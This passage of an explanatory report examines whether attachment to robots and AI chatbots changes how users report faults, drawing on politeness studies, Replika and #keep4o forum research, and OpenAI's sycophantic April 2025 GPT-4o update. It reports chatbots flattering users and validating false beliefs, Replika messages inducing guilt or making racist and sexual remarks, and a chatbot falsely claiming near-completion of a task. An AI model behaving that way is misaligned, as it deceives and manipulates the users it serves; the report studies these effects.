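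Kahn and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that people will form increasingly intimate and trusting relationships with humanoid robots as the robots become more social. They also ask whether designers should encourage such intimacy, and in which settings. To find out whether fondness makes people more likely to keep a robot's secret than decency alone would, researchers would need to compare two robots that are equally sociable but not equally likeable, such as a friendly tour guide and an arrogant one that converses just as well.

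### Asking a computer's users how well it did

A robot's presence may matter because people are more tactful when the one asking for their opinion is also the one being judged. Reeves and Nass (1996), whose "teammate" effect Drzakowski could not reproduce, use their own book as an example. If one of them called a reader to ask how she liked it, she would probably politely say it was fine, but she might be less positive if somebody else called. They argue that people show the same courtesy to computers.

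*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports two experiments. In the first, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then answered questions about how well it had performed. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical one, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably than the other two groups did, and their ratings varied less. The second experiment, with 30 people and computers that used a voice, gave the same result.

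The computer's performance did not depend on where people rated it, so any difference in the ratings must come from how the researchers collected them. Politeness toward the programmer cannot easily explain the difference between the two computers, since participants had no reason to think that the programmer would see only the answers typed on the first.

The computer gave each person 20 facts about American culture and a test of 12 questions, then told everyone they had answered the same eight correctly. It praised its own teaching as it went through the answers, so everyone knew what a polite reply would be. It did little to seem human, calling itself "this computer", never "I", and using no language that suggested emotions. People then rated the tutoring and the scoring on 21 adjectives, such as "competent", "helpful" and "warm".

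The smaller variation in the ratings was meant as further evidence of politeness, since people telling the same white lie tend to give more similar answers than people giving honest opinions of a tutor. But people might also give similar answers because they agree, so this is weaker evidence than the higher ratings.

If politeness does raise ratings, it won't necessarily distort every comparison. If two equally sociable machines each ask their own users for a rating, both might gain a point, and the better one would still score higher. The comparison becomes unfair when one machine is more sociable and gains more. The Robovie result suggests that this could happen, although people in that study were keeping a secret, not giving a rating.

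### The same experiment with 132 people

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 text-based experiment with the original scripts and content. CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that people automatically respond to computers as they would to other people. Of 132 participants recruited at Radboud University in the Netherlands, 74 rated the computer they had used on that same computer, and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room.

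In the original experiment, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. In Heyselaar's it was 5.7 on both. The answers also varied about equally in the two groups, so neither of the original signs of politeness appeared.

The original difference was roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is remarkably large for an effect of politeness on questionnaire answers. It came from groups of about ten people each, and samples that small can produce very large differences by chance. Heyselaar's experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference a third as large. Its results are consistent with a slight politeness effect, up to about a third of a standard deviation, but not with one close to the size reported in the 1990s.

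Heyselaar acknowledges that the study may have missed a real effect. People now tend to assume that computers share information over the internet, so participants may have thought that the first computer would have access to what they typed on the second, and been polite on both. A group that answered on paper might have tested this, because a desktop computer has no access to a paper form. But Heyselaar left out the original study's paper group, reasoning that people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness.

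### Whether politeness wears off

Heyselaar proposes that people treat a machine as a social being only while that kind of machine is new. The students in the original experiment used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was unusual. Heyselaar cites studies that found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, and others that found none to a text-based chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

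These dates do not fit the proposal very well. Most people were not familiar with chatbots in 2003. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002) concluded in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* that people are not polite towards small computers, when handheld computers were newer to most people than desktops. FORRT's catalogue of replications includes an entry, *Are People Polite to Computers?*, that lists a 2020 attempt by Leichtmann and Nitsch to find the effect with robots. The data did not support their hypotheses, although few people had much experience of social robots at the time.

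Another explanation is that the first experiments overestimated the effect because they were so small. Heyselaar's result can't settle which explanation is right, since ratings would be equal in 2022 whether the effect had worn off or had never existed. The small-sample explanation needs fewer assumptions and gives less reason to expect that a new kind of machine will bring the politeness back.

Research on chatbots is compatible with either view. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated most of a 2019 study to see whether its findings still held after rapid changes in the technology. A chatbot that wrote in a conversational, human style still gave people a stronger sense of dealing with someone, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original study. Familiarity with chatbots could have reduced them, though repeated studies often find smaller effects even when nothing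 has changed. The study measured how people perceived a company's chatbot and did not test whether they would criticise it while talking to it.

In a more recent experiment, people had time to get used to a robot at home. Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *One size fits all?*, lent 32 people a Cozmo, a small robot that displays emotions, recognises faces and plays games. They had to spend at least 20 minutes with it on each of three days. Before and after, they took a test of everyday consideration in which they chose one of three objects, such as two blue pens and a black one, knowing that the robot would choose next. The robot has a choice of colours only if the person takes a blue pen.

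After three days, people saw Cozmo as more human-like but did not make more considerate choices. This is evidence against the idea that anthropomorphism automatically makes people treat a machine kindly. But a robot has little use for a pen, so people may have thought it had no preferences to consider. Nientimp and colleagues ran a second study with objects that people had judged equally valuable to humans and robots, and participants were more considerate than in earlier studies.

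People seem to protect robots more when the robot has more at stake. Nientimp and colleagues cite an experiment by Wieringa and colleagues in which people who saw a mind in robots were willing to do dull tasks to protect one from harassment. A fault report might feel like more of a threat to the robot than a choice of pens does, at least to someone who expects the manufacturer to scrap the robot. So the Cozmo result does not rule out that people would withhold a report for a robot's sake.

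### Three reasons to say nothing

Robovie's visitors may have wanted to spare its feelings, keep a promise to it, or avoid an awkward moment for themselves. All three motives lead to silence, but they depend on different things.

Sparing a robot's feelings makes sense only if you suspect, at least for the moment, that it has some. The man who felt bad about refusing BERT2 the job may have suspected this. But a complaint can't hurt a robot's feelings if the robot never learns about it.

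A promise is different, because people usually think that a promise to a friend still binds them when the friend has left the room. To feel bound by a promise to a robot, a person must think of it as something they can owe loyalty to, even if it has no feelings. Few of the visitors who met the rudimentary Robovie seem to have thought of it this way. It asked for secrecy too, and about nine in ten told the experimenter anyway.

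People can feel uncomfortable around a robot without believing it has an inner life. In *Freedom comes at a cost?*, a study of how people perceive a social robot, participants described failed conversations with it as awkward. One said that when something went wrong with only a screen, "nobody saw that", but that a face and a voice made it feel more like a social interaction. Someone who feels watched by a robot may avoid criticising it aloud while it is present.

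Researchers could separate the motives by changing who learns about the complaint. The table gives the most likely behaviour if each motive acted alone. In the middle case, somebody reads the robot the complaints, but nobody can trace them to their writers.

| Motive for silence | The robot is absent and will never know | The form is anonymous, but the robot hears the complaint | The fault is dangerous |
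|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing the robot's feelings | Tells | Stays silent | Tells |
| Keeping a promise to it | Stays silent | Mostly stays silent | Usually tells, perhaps after hesitating |
| Avoiding one's own discomfort | Mostly tells | Tells | Tells, unless the report exposes the person's own mistake |

Removing the robot should therefore show who is loyal to it, because only people who feel bound by a promise have much reason to stay silent in its absence. An anonymous form should show whether the others are protecting the robot or themselves. These predictions assume that each person has only one motive, but a real person could easily have all three.

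The lab tour doesn't separate the motives, because the robot had asked for secrecy and was there to witness any betrayal. The politeness experiment is more informative in one way. Nobody had promised the computer anything, so any extra praise would have had to come from concern for it or discomfort at criticising it. Heyselaar's equal ratings suggest that neither motive much affects how people rate a desktop computer, provided participants didn't think the two machines were connected. The ratings provide no evidence about loyalty. The woman who told BERT2 it had the job and then chose a different robot on the questionnaire acted as if she wanted to spare its feelings or get through an awkward moment, not as a loyal friend would.

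A human questioner can also create discomfort. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) put 40 students through a mock job interview with a recorded voice, distorted to pass for either a person or a machine. Half believed the interviewer was human and half believed it was a computer. Those who believed it was human smiled more and filled the silence after 47 per cent of the questions, compared with 28 per cent in the other group. But when the experimenter later gave everyone a form to rate the interviewer, the two groups' ratings did not clearly differ.

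The study was too small to rule out a modest difference in the ratings. Still, it suggests that people make more effort to please a person than a machine, and that this effort may not carry over to a form they fill in afterwards. If so, a friendly employee who telephones to ask how the robot is working may hear fewer complaints than a form would collect. But the call might instead bring in more complaints, because it reaches people who would never look for the form. Aharoni and Fridlund also found that students liked the interviewer more when it had offered them the job, whether they believed it was a person or a computer, so a machine that brings good news may get better ratings than it deserves.

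Much of the reason people stayed silent in the lab tour should not apply to an owner at home, so 59 per cent is probably far too high an estimate of how many owners would keep quiet for such reasons. The exception is a report that has consequences for the machine itself. The household that hesitated to exchange Spot was not worried about the robot overhearing them, and an anonymous form would not have helped if the remedy was still to replace the robot.

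A fault should weaken all three motives if people recognise that it is dangerous, because few would let somebody get hurt to spare a robot embarrassment. But not everyone will recognise the danger. If a robot says in confidence that its arm sometimes twitches, a visitor may think this is harmless and keep it secret, while an engineer would want to check the joint before anyone stood next to the robot again.

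## What users attached to AI chatbots complain about

The people who kept Robovie's secret had known the robot for only 20 minutes. Some people have talked to the same AI chatbot for months or years and call it a friend or partner. These users complain a great deal when something cuts them off from the chatbot or changes its personality, which would be surprising if affection made people keep quiet about faults. They may be less likely to object when it flatters them or agrees with a false belief, but there is much less evidence for this.

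### Four years of posts about Replika

The app Replika gives each user a chatbot companion that can act as a friend or romantic partner. In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) studied what people wrote about it on r/Replika, an unofficial fan forum on Reddit, from March 2017 to 1 January 2021. Of about 158,000 posts and comments, 14,081 contained at least one of 321 words or phrases related to errors or intimacy. Vidler and Middleweek sorted these into overlapping categories and used a program called VADER to score their tone from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive).

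| Category | Posts and comments | Share of the 14,081 | Average tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional errors, such as crashes and failed logins | 3,126 | 22% | +0.035 |
| Language errors, such as scripted or nonsensical replies | 2,868 | 20% | +0.074 |
| Context errors, such as forgetting what the user said | 1,800 | 13% | +0.069 |
| Lost progress, such as a wiped history | 866 | 6% | +0.067 |
| Intimacy language, such as "I love" or "best friend" | 7,032 | 50% | +0.198 |

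Posts about functional errors had the least positive tone, but their average VADER score of +0.035 is still neutral by the usual cutoffs. A neutral average can come from many calm posts or from a mix of furious and cheerful ones. Tone hardly matters for fault reporting, since a calm description of a crash is as useful to an engineer as an angry one.

In December 2020, an update wiped the history that many companion chatbots had built up with their users, and people reported that they could not reconnect. The number of posts tripled in the following weeks. Vidler and Middleweek describe the reaction as grief, but the average tone fell only to +0.102, still more positive than the average for any category of error. Their evidence for grief therefore comes from reading the posts, which they leave unquoted to protect the users. The tripling is better evidence that people complained, although the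 study has no comparison forum and ends within weeks of the update.

The published counts also allow a rough check on whether affectionate users kept quiet about errors. Of the 7,032 posts with intimacy language, 976 (14 per cent) also mentioned an error. If the 14,081 posts are all those in the forum that matched the list, fewer than 5 per cent of the other posts mentioned one. On that assumption, posts with intimacy language were about three times as likely to mention an error, whereas they would be less likely to do so if affection kept users quiet.

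This check is crude. Longer posts are more likely to contain words of both kinds, and "I love" counts as intimacy even if the user loves a new feature. The search also matched parts of words, so "flag" would count as a complaint about "lag". Vidler and Middleweek have not yet tested their word list against posts sorted by hand. Like the forum where Sung and colleagues found their Roomba owners, r/Replika includes only people who chose to post.

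### Complaining instead of leaving

A user who is indifferent to a chatbot can download another one when it breaks and never tell the company why. Someone who loves a particular chatbot has more reason to complain, because only the company can bring it back. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses to a declining product "exit" and "voice". Attachment makes exit harder, so it could raise P(tell), the last probability in the formula for expected reports.

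*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) analysed Reddit posts from before and after Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, and after OpenAI introduced the GPT-5 model in ChatGPT. In both cases, users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to showed signs of poor mental health more often than other users, and more often longed to have the old version back. A plea for the old version counts as a fault report if the company reads it, although it may contain little information about what went wrong technically.

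Similar distress has followed changes to many other chatbots. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) lists 30 cases in which a company withdrew, restricted or altered an AI companion. For 19 of them, it analyses 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, even when the analysis accounted for trends in three other forums. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change removed or severely restricted what users relied on to keep the relationship going.

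However, this does not show how often such changes lead to complaints. Do and colleagues included a change only if users had lost the companion completely or if they found a record of users reacting badly, so their list leaves out smaller changes that users accepted in silence.

Attachment may also help people notice changes. According to *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, users develop their own ways of detecting and describing small differences between model versions. About 22 per cent of their discussions about models concerned a personality that seemed to drift even though the version had stayed the same. These users may be very good at detecting real changes, or they may mistake ordinary variation for change. Determining which would require a record of what the company had altered.

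Some attached users do leave. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, summarises a Norwegian study that followed 25 Replika users. Updates and technical glitches damaged their trust, made the chatbot seem like someone else, and led people to abandon the relationship. After leaving, they give the company no more feedback than an indifferent user who switched apps.

### The protests over GPT-4o

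Attached users may protest the removal of a model even when it has not malfunctioned. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. After an outcry, OpenAI restored it as an option within days. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others made ordinary product complaints, saying that GPT-5 was less creative or less reliable for professional tasks.

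Many people objected to losing a choice. Posts that mentioned this loss were nearly twice as likely as other posts to make claims about users' rights (28 per cent against 15 per cent), but they were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. A person could make the same complaint about software they felt no attachment to. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users as a whole.

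The second protest was larger. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing changes to it, and some gave two. Of these, 37 per cent cited trust or the relationship, 31 per cent the way GPT-4o talked, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. Of the posts that made a demand, 46 per cent asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 per cent asked for access to GPT-4o. These percentages are approximate, because an AI model sorted the posts and Wu has only partly checked the results.

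A small group can produce a large number of complaints. The posts in Wu's collection came from 6,270 accounts, which wrote almost ten each on average. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked the model, since users had to select it instead of the default. Still, a company that counted posts to judge how many people a problem affected would greatly overestimate the number.

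Attached users can also report a safeguard as a fault. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to a different model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. According to Do and colleagues, some users complained that this interrupted established conversations and took them away from the model they preferred for emotional subjects. Such a complaint was a valid fault report if the switch happened during a harmless chat, but if the user needed safer advice, the switch worked as intended, and a developer who treated the complaint as a fault report might remove a useful protection.

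Loud complaints can misidentify the problem. Protesters called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims across several generations of the model and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. The users may still have noticed a real difference, such as a change in style, and described it as a loss of empathy.

### Putting up with errors because a chatbot is useful

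A person who keeps using a faulty chatbot may simply think that it does more good than harm, even if this can look like devotion. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily users of AI chatbots (18 in the United States, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Germany). Between April and July 2025, the participants kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. The researchers, several of whom worked for Google, found that even serious errors did not significantly change how people used AI if they felt it had made them more capable.

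One participant, a business owner whom the study calls Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It said several times that it had nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She told it, "I just cannot do this with you right now", but kept using it. She also credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult. A missed deadline is minor compared with that, and a person could think so without being fond of the chatbot.

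Others expected little accuracy. Sal, a medical student, asked for investment advice and later found that the chatbot had invented an important figure. He laughed it off, saying that it could not break his trust because he had never trusted it. Teddy, a salesman, switched to a rival chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck on a task.

Teddy's choice suggests that offering users an equally capable replacement could help separate usefulness from affection. Someone who cares only about usefulness should accept the replacement, while the user who missed Rui would refuse it. The test is imperfect because a chatbot that remembers a user's history may be more useful than a more capable one without that history. Some people have both motives. Angela, another participant, called her chatbot a "big sister" and credited it with reversing her prediabetes.

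Beacock and colleagues studied whether people kept using chatbots, not whether they reported errors. Rhonda described the failure clearly to an interviewer and complained to the chatbot itself, but Beacock and colleagues do not report whether she told the company. If she didn't, the company's usage figures would show her continued use but not her complaint.

Low confidence can also keep users from reporting faults. Lila, who had struggled with self-doubt before she used AI, got stuck revising work emails with ChatGPT again and again, then berated herself for wasting time. She assumed ChatGPT wrote much better than she could. A user who thinks this way may never blame the chatbot for a bad answer, whether or not she likes the chatbot.

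An experiment with an unfamiliar tool gives a baseline for how people react to errors when they have had no time to grow fond of it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. Each participant saw it make one, three or five errors, then bid for the chance to use it on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

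Errors put people off, but not by much. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, a try would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Their bids fell by only 6 cents. This was not necessarily a mistake, because people had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have expected different results. But it shows that a mild reaction to errors is not evidence of affection.

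### Users who feel responsible for a chatbot's feelings

Some users believe that a chatbot needs their care, which could give them a reason to excuse its behaviour. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises Laestadius and colleagues' study of 582 Reddit posts about Replika from 2017 to 2021. Users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, which they had to attend to. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, one person who was torn about their relationship with an AI companion asked whether leaving would truly hurt it.

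Replika sometimes encouraged users to feel guilty. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) classifies harmful messages from the chatbot, including some that expressed jealousy when users talked about their human relationships. A message that makes a user feel guilty is a fault in a companion app, and the guilt could discourage the user from reporting it.

Yet many users did speak up about disturbing behaviour. *Technically Love* identifies a group of 185 posts about it. In one, a user wrote that their Replika had said it would have to reconsider its feelings because the user was not white, blonde and blue-eyed. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) found that reviewers of the app frequently complained about uninvited sexual behaviour. Some suggested that other users had corrupted the chatbot by talking to it sexually. This explanation shifts some of the blame from the machine to other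 people, but these reviewers still told the company what happened.

These studies do not show that attached users excused behaviour that less attached users would have reported. They are based on what people wrote, so they leave out anyone who felt too guilty to write. Embarrassment may also keep people quiet. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a 32-year-old man said he would not be comfortable letting his family and friends know about his relationship with Replika. He might be equally reluctant to send a stranger at the company a transcript of an intimate conversation.

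### Faults that please the user

An outage deprives users of the chatbot, whereas flattery can please them. If a chatbot calls a weak business plan brilliant, the user may go away happy and never discover the error. Attachment could therefore have opposite effects on reports of outages and reports of flattery, as the table sets out.

| Reporting step | Outage or change of personality | Flattery or a confirmed false belief |
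|---|---|---|
| Notice | More likely, because the user knows how the chatbot normally behaves | Less likely, because the user has little reason to check a welcome answer |
| Blame | Easier, because the user can blame the company | Harder, because the user has to find fault with the companion |
| Judge worth reporting | More likely, because the relationship is at stake | Less likely, because the answer felt kind or helpful |
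| Tell | More likely, because a complaint may bring the companion back | Less likely, because a correction may change the companion |

The blaming step helps explain why the GPT-4o protesters spoke up when the visitors who kept Robovie's secret did not. Demanding a companion's return is a way of defending it, so loyalty is a reason to complain. One protester even defended GPT-5, writing that it was not to blame for OpenAI's greed.

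Many users recognise flattery and dislike it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the large Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, dated July to December 2025. Some users compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other chatbots. Others tested it, including a startup founder who proposed bad business ideas and found it supported them all. But users who were isolated, traumatised or struggling with their mental health often wanted affirming answers.

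The forum is a poor place to find out how many people fail to notice flattery, because someone who believes the praise has no reason to write about it. People who want affirmation are not necessarily attached to the chatbot, and not every affirming answer is a fault, since a chatbot can offer a grieving person sympathy without saying anything false.

*I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or do not ask chatbots for personal advice, comes closer to comparing fond users with others. Some participants disliked how agreeable chatbots were, and one who viewed AI very negatively warned that this could be dangerous. Those who were more favourable to AI tended to value the validation, often because they had few people to support them. This fits the prediction that fond users object less to flattery. But people may come to like AI because they enjoy agreement, and loneliness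 could cause both. The participants also gave opinions about agreeable chatbots in general rather than deciding whether to report a particular answer.

There is fairly good evidence that attached users complain when they lose a companion or it changes, and in one comparison they were more likely than others to ask for the old version back. It is unclear whether they report a larger share of the faults of this kind that they experience, because none of these studies counted how many outages each group had. The prediction about pleasing faults has only indirect support. Testing it would require giving attached and indifferent users the same flattering mistake and counting how many in each group report it.

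Obvious flattery can cause an outcry. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) contrasts the complaints in April 2025, when many users found an update to GPT-4o unbearably flattering, with those in August, when many missed the model's personality. It does not show whether the same people complained both times. If they were mostly different people, the reason may be that users who have grown fond of a chatbot experience the removal of flattery as a change in its personality. A developer that corrected subtler flattery might then receive few complaints before the correction and many after it.

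## User ratings as evidence that an AI system is safe

Some chatbot users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. AI companies use these ratings to train their models and to decide whether a new version is ready for release. The ratings are good evidence of whether an answer pleased the user but weaker evidence of whether it was accurate or safe, especially when the user liked the error.

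### How companies collect and use ratings

Claude.ai is the website for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down there anonymously shares the full text of the conversation with the company, according to Anthropic's summary of a study of Claude's users. An engineer can then read what went wrong, so a thumbs-down can be a detailed fault report even if the user doesn't describe the problem, as a robot vacuum owner would have to.

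OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ratings can enter training. A model first learns from examples of good answers. It then writes its own answers to prompts, and the company scores them with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and the company decides how much weight each one gets. Many developers also train a separate "preference model" to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as a reward.

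Ratings also help companies judge a finished version. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they use it. After the release, the company watches user feedback for signs of trouble.

Users who rate conversations are not a random sample of all users. Anthropic notes that they may differ from other users, and that people are more likely to rate a conversation that was notably helpful or bad. In a sample of 563,612 rated Claude.ai conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, 79.8 per cent had a thumbs-up, but this does not mean that about 80 per cent of all conversations went well.

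Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9,000 users have a good conversation with a chatbot and 1,000 have a bad one. If 4 per cent of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 9 per cent of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the company gets 360 thumbs-up and 90 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 80 per cent. If fondness for the chatbot then makes dissatisfied users half as likely to press thumbs-down, approval rises to 89 per cent even though the chatbot has not improved.

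Approval in the Claude.ai sample rose from 73 per cent in December 2024 to 84 per cent in July 2025. Better models could explain this, but so could a change in who was rating or what they chose to rate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that users later campaigned to keep, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too sycophantic, meaning too inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI said the updated model also fuelled anger, validated doubts and urged impulsive actions, and recognised that this could be a safety problem.

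The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, since they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no figures for how much each change contributed, so it is unclear whether the ratings were a major or a minor cause.

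Before a release, expert testers at OpenAI spend time talking to the new model. Some of them said this one felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Its other automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

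The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account of 2 May, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and give its expert testers more say. It also said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good.

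The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and a test that counts thumbs-ups will record the flattery as an improvement. The expert testers could notice the problem because they judged the model's behavior rather than its popularity with users.

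Users in the test liked a version that many people complained about a few days later. One possible reason is that compliments can become irritating with repetition, which a short test may miss. Another possible reason is that an average can hide serious failures. Suppose the old version pleases 800 of 1,000 users and mildly annoys the other 200, while the new one pleases 830, mildly annoys 150 and encourages 20 to do something dangerous. Approval rises from 80 to 83 per cent even if all 20 press thumbs-down, because their ratings count no more than those of users who were mildly annoyed.

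The episode is evidence that ratings can reward agreeable behaviour, but not that affection was the reason. Some users in the A/B test may have been attached to ChatGPT, but others may just have enjoyed the compliments.

### How a small bias grows

A simple formula shows how a preference for warmth can lead a developer to choose a worse model:

**rating = quality + β × warmth**

Quality is how well the answers meet the developer's own standards, such as accuracy and sound advice. Warmth is how friendly and agreeable the answers seem. β (beta) is the number of points users add to their rating for each point of warmth. If β is zero, the ratings measure quality alone. The table compares two invented versions of a chatbot, with β set to 0.5.

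| Version | Quality | Warmth | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 7 | 2 | 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.0 |
| Warmer | 6 | 5 | 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5 |

A developer who releases the higher-rated version will choose the warmer one, although its answers are worse. In this example, the warmer version gets the higher rating whenever β is greater than one third, because its three extra points of warmth then outweigh the one point of quality it lacks. Collecting more ratings would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice, because a large sample averages out random differences between users but not a preference that most of them share.

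The loss grows if the developer keeps choosing this way. Suppose it starts with the more accurate version and makes five updates, choosing between two candidates each time. The first raises quality by 0.2 and leaves warmth unchanged, so its rating rises by 0.2. The second lowers quality by 0.2 but raises warmth by 1, so its rating rises by 0.3. If the developer always chooses the second, the five updates raise the rating from 8.0 to 9.5 and lower quality from 7 to 6. Always choosing the first would raise quality to 8, but the rating only to 9.0.

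Affection could make this worse. If a warmer chatbot makes people fond of it, and fond people give more credit for warmth (β), then β will rise with each update. Nobody has measured this, and the opposite could happen, since attached users might judge a familiar chatbot more strictly when its advice gets worse.

The formula also gives warmth no value of its own. A person whose mother has just died may be better off with a kind answer than a blunt one, and a higher rating for the kind answer would then be correct. Warmth misleads the developer only when users overvalue it, and experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

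### Do people rate agreeable answers higher?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Participants rated an AI's replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality when it took their side in a dispute. In one experiment, 800 people chatted with an AI about a conflict in their own lives. In the other two, people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a single reply.

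Participants who got sycophantic replies trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often called the sycophantic AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". Users have to notice a fault before they can report it, so a user who mistakes flattery for objective judgment will not report the flattery.

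The experiments compared an AI that endorsed people's behaviour with one that disapproved of it. They had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking criticism as well as enjoying agreement.

In one of their experiments, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the reply from warm and human-like to neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how people rated the reply's quality, but they gave higher ratings when the reply told them they were in the right. So "warmth" in the formula may need to mean agreement more than friendliness, at least for a first impression. The experiment doesn't show what effect a friendly tone would have over several months.

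*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same AI model that differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the default version had no special instructions. The researchers first tested how often each version answered accurately when a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer. They then had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one of the versions, and another 198 use one to get feedback on emails they had written.

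| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than the other three |
| Default | 59.6% | Not significantly different from the sycophantic versions |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | Not significantly different from the default |

The objective version was by far the most accurate, but people liked it least and trusted it less than the default. However, making the default more sycophantic did not significantly improve its ratings. One reason may be that the default already sided with users' stated opinions 71.7 per cent of the time on one test. With only about 50 people per version in each study, a modest difference could also have gone undetected.

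The low ratings for the objective version do not show that people preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from a separate test and a discussion about the four-day week has no correct answer to check against. The people who wrote emails produced final drafts of about the same quality with either version, so they may reasonably have preferred the more pleasant one. The danger arises when a developer relies on the same ratings to choose an assistant for medical questions.

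People sometimes rate flattery lower when they recognise it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies ranging from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". They rated neutral or affirmative replies higher than critical ones, but their ratings fell once the replies became openly sycophantic. In most conditions, they also found the most flattering replies less warm. The fall was somewhat smaller for some personal conflicts, where people may tolerate more reassurance.

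People may use different standards when they choose an AI to keep talking to than when they rate the quality of its answers. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company would therefore get different answers if it asked people which AI they wanted to keep using and which gave objective advice.

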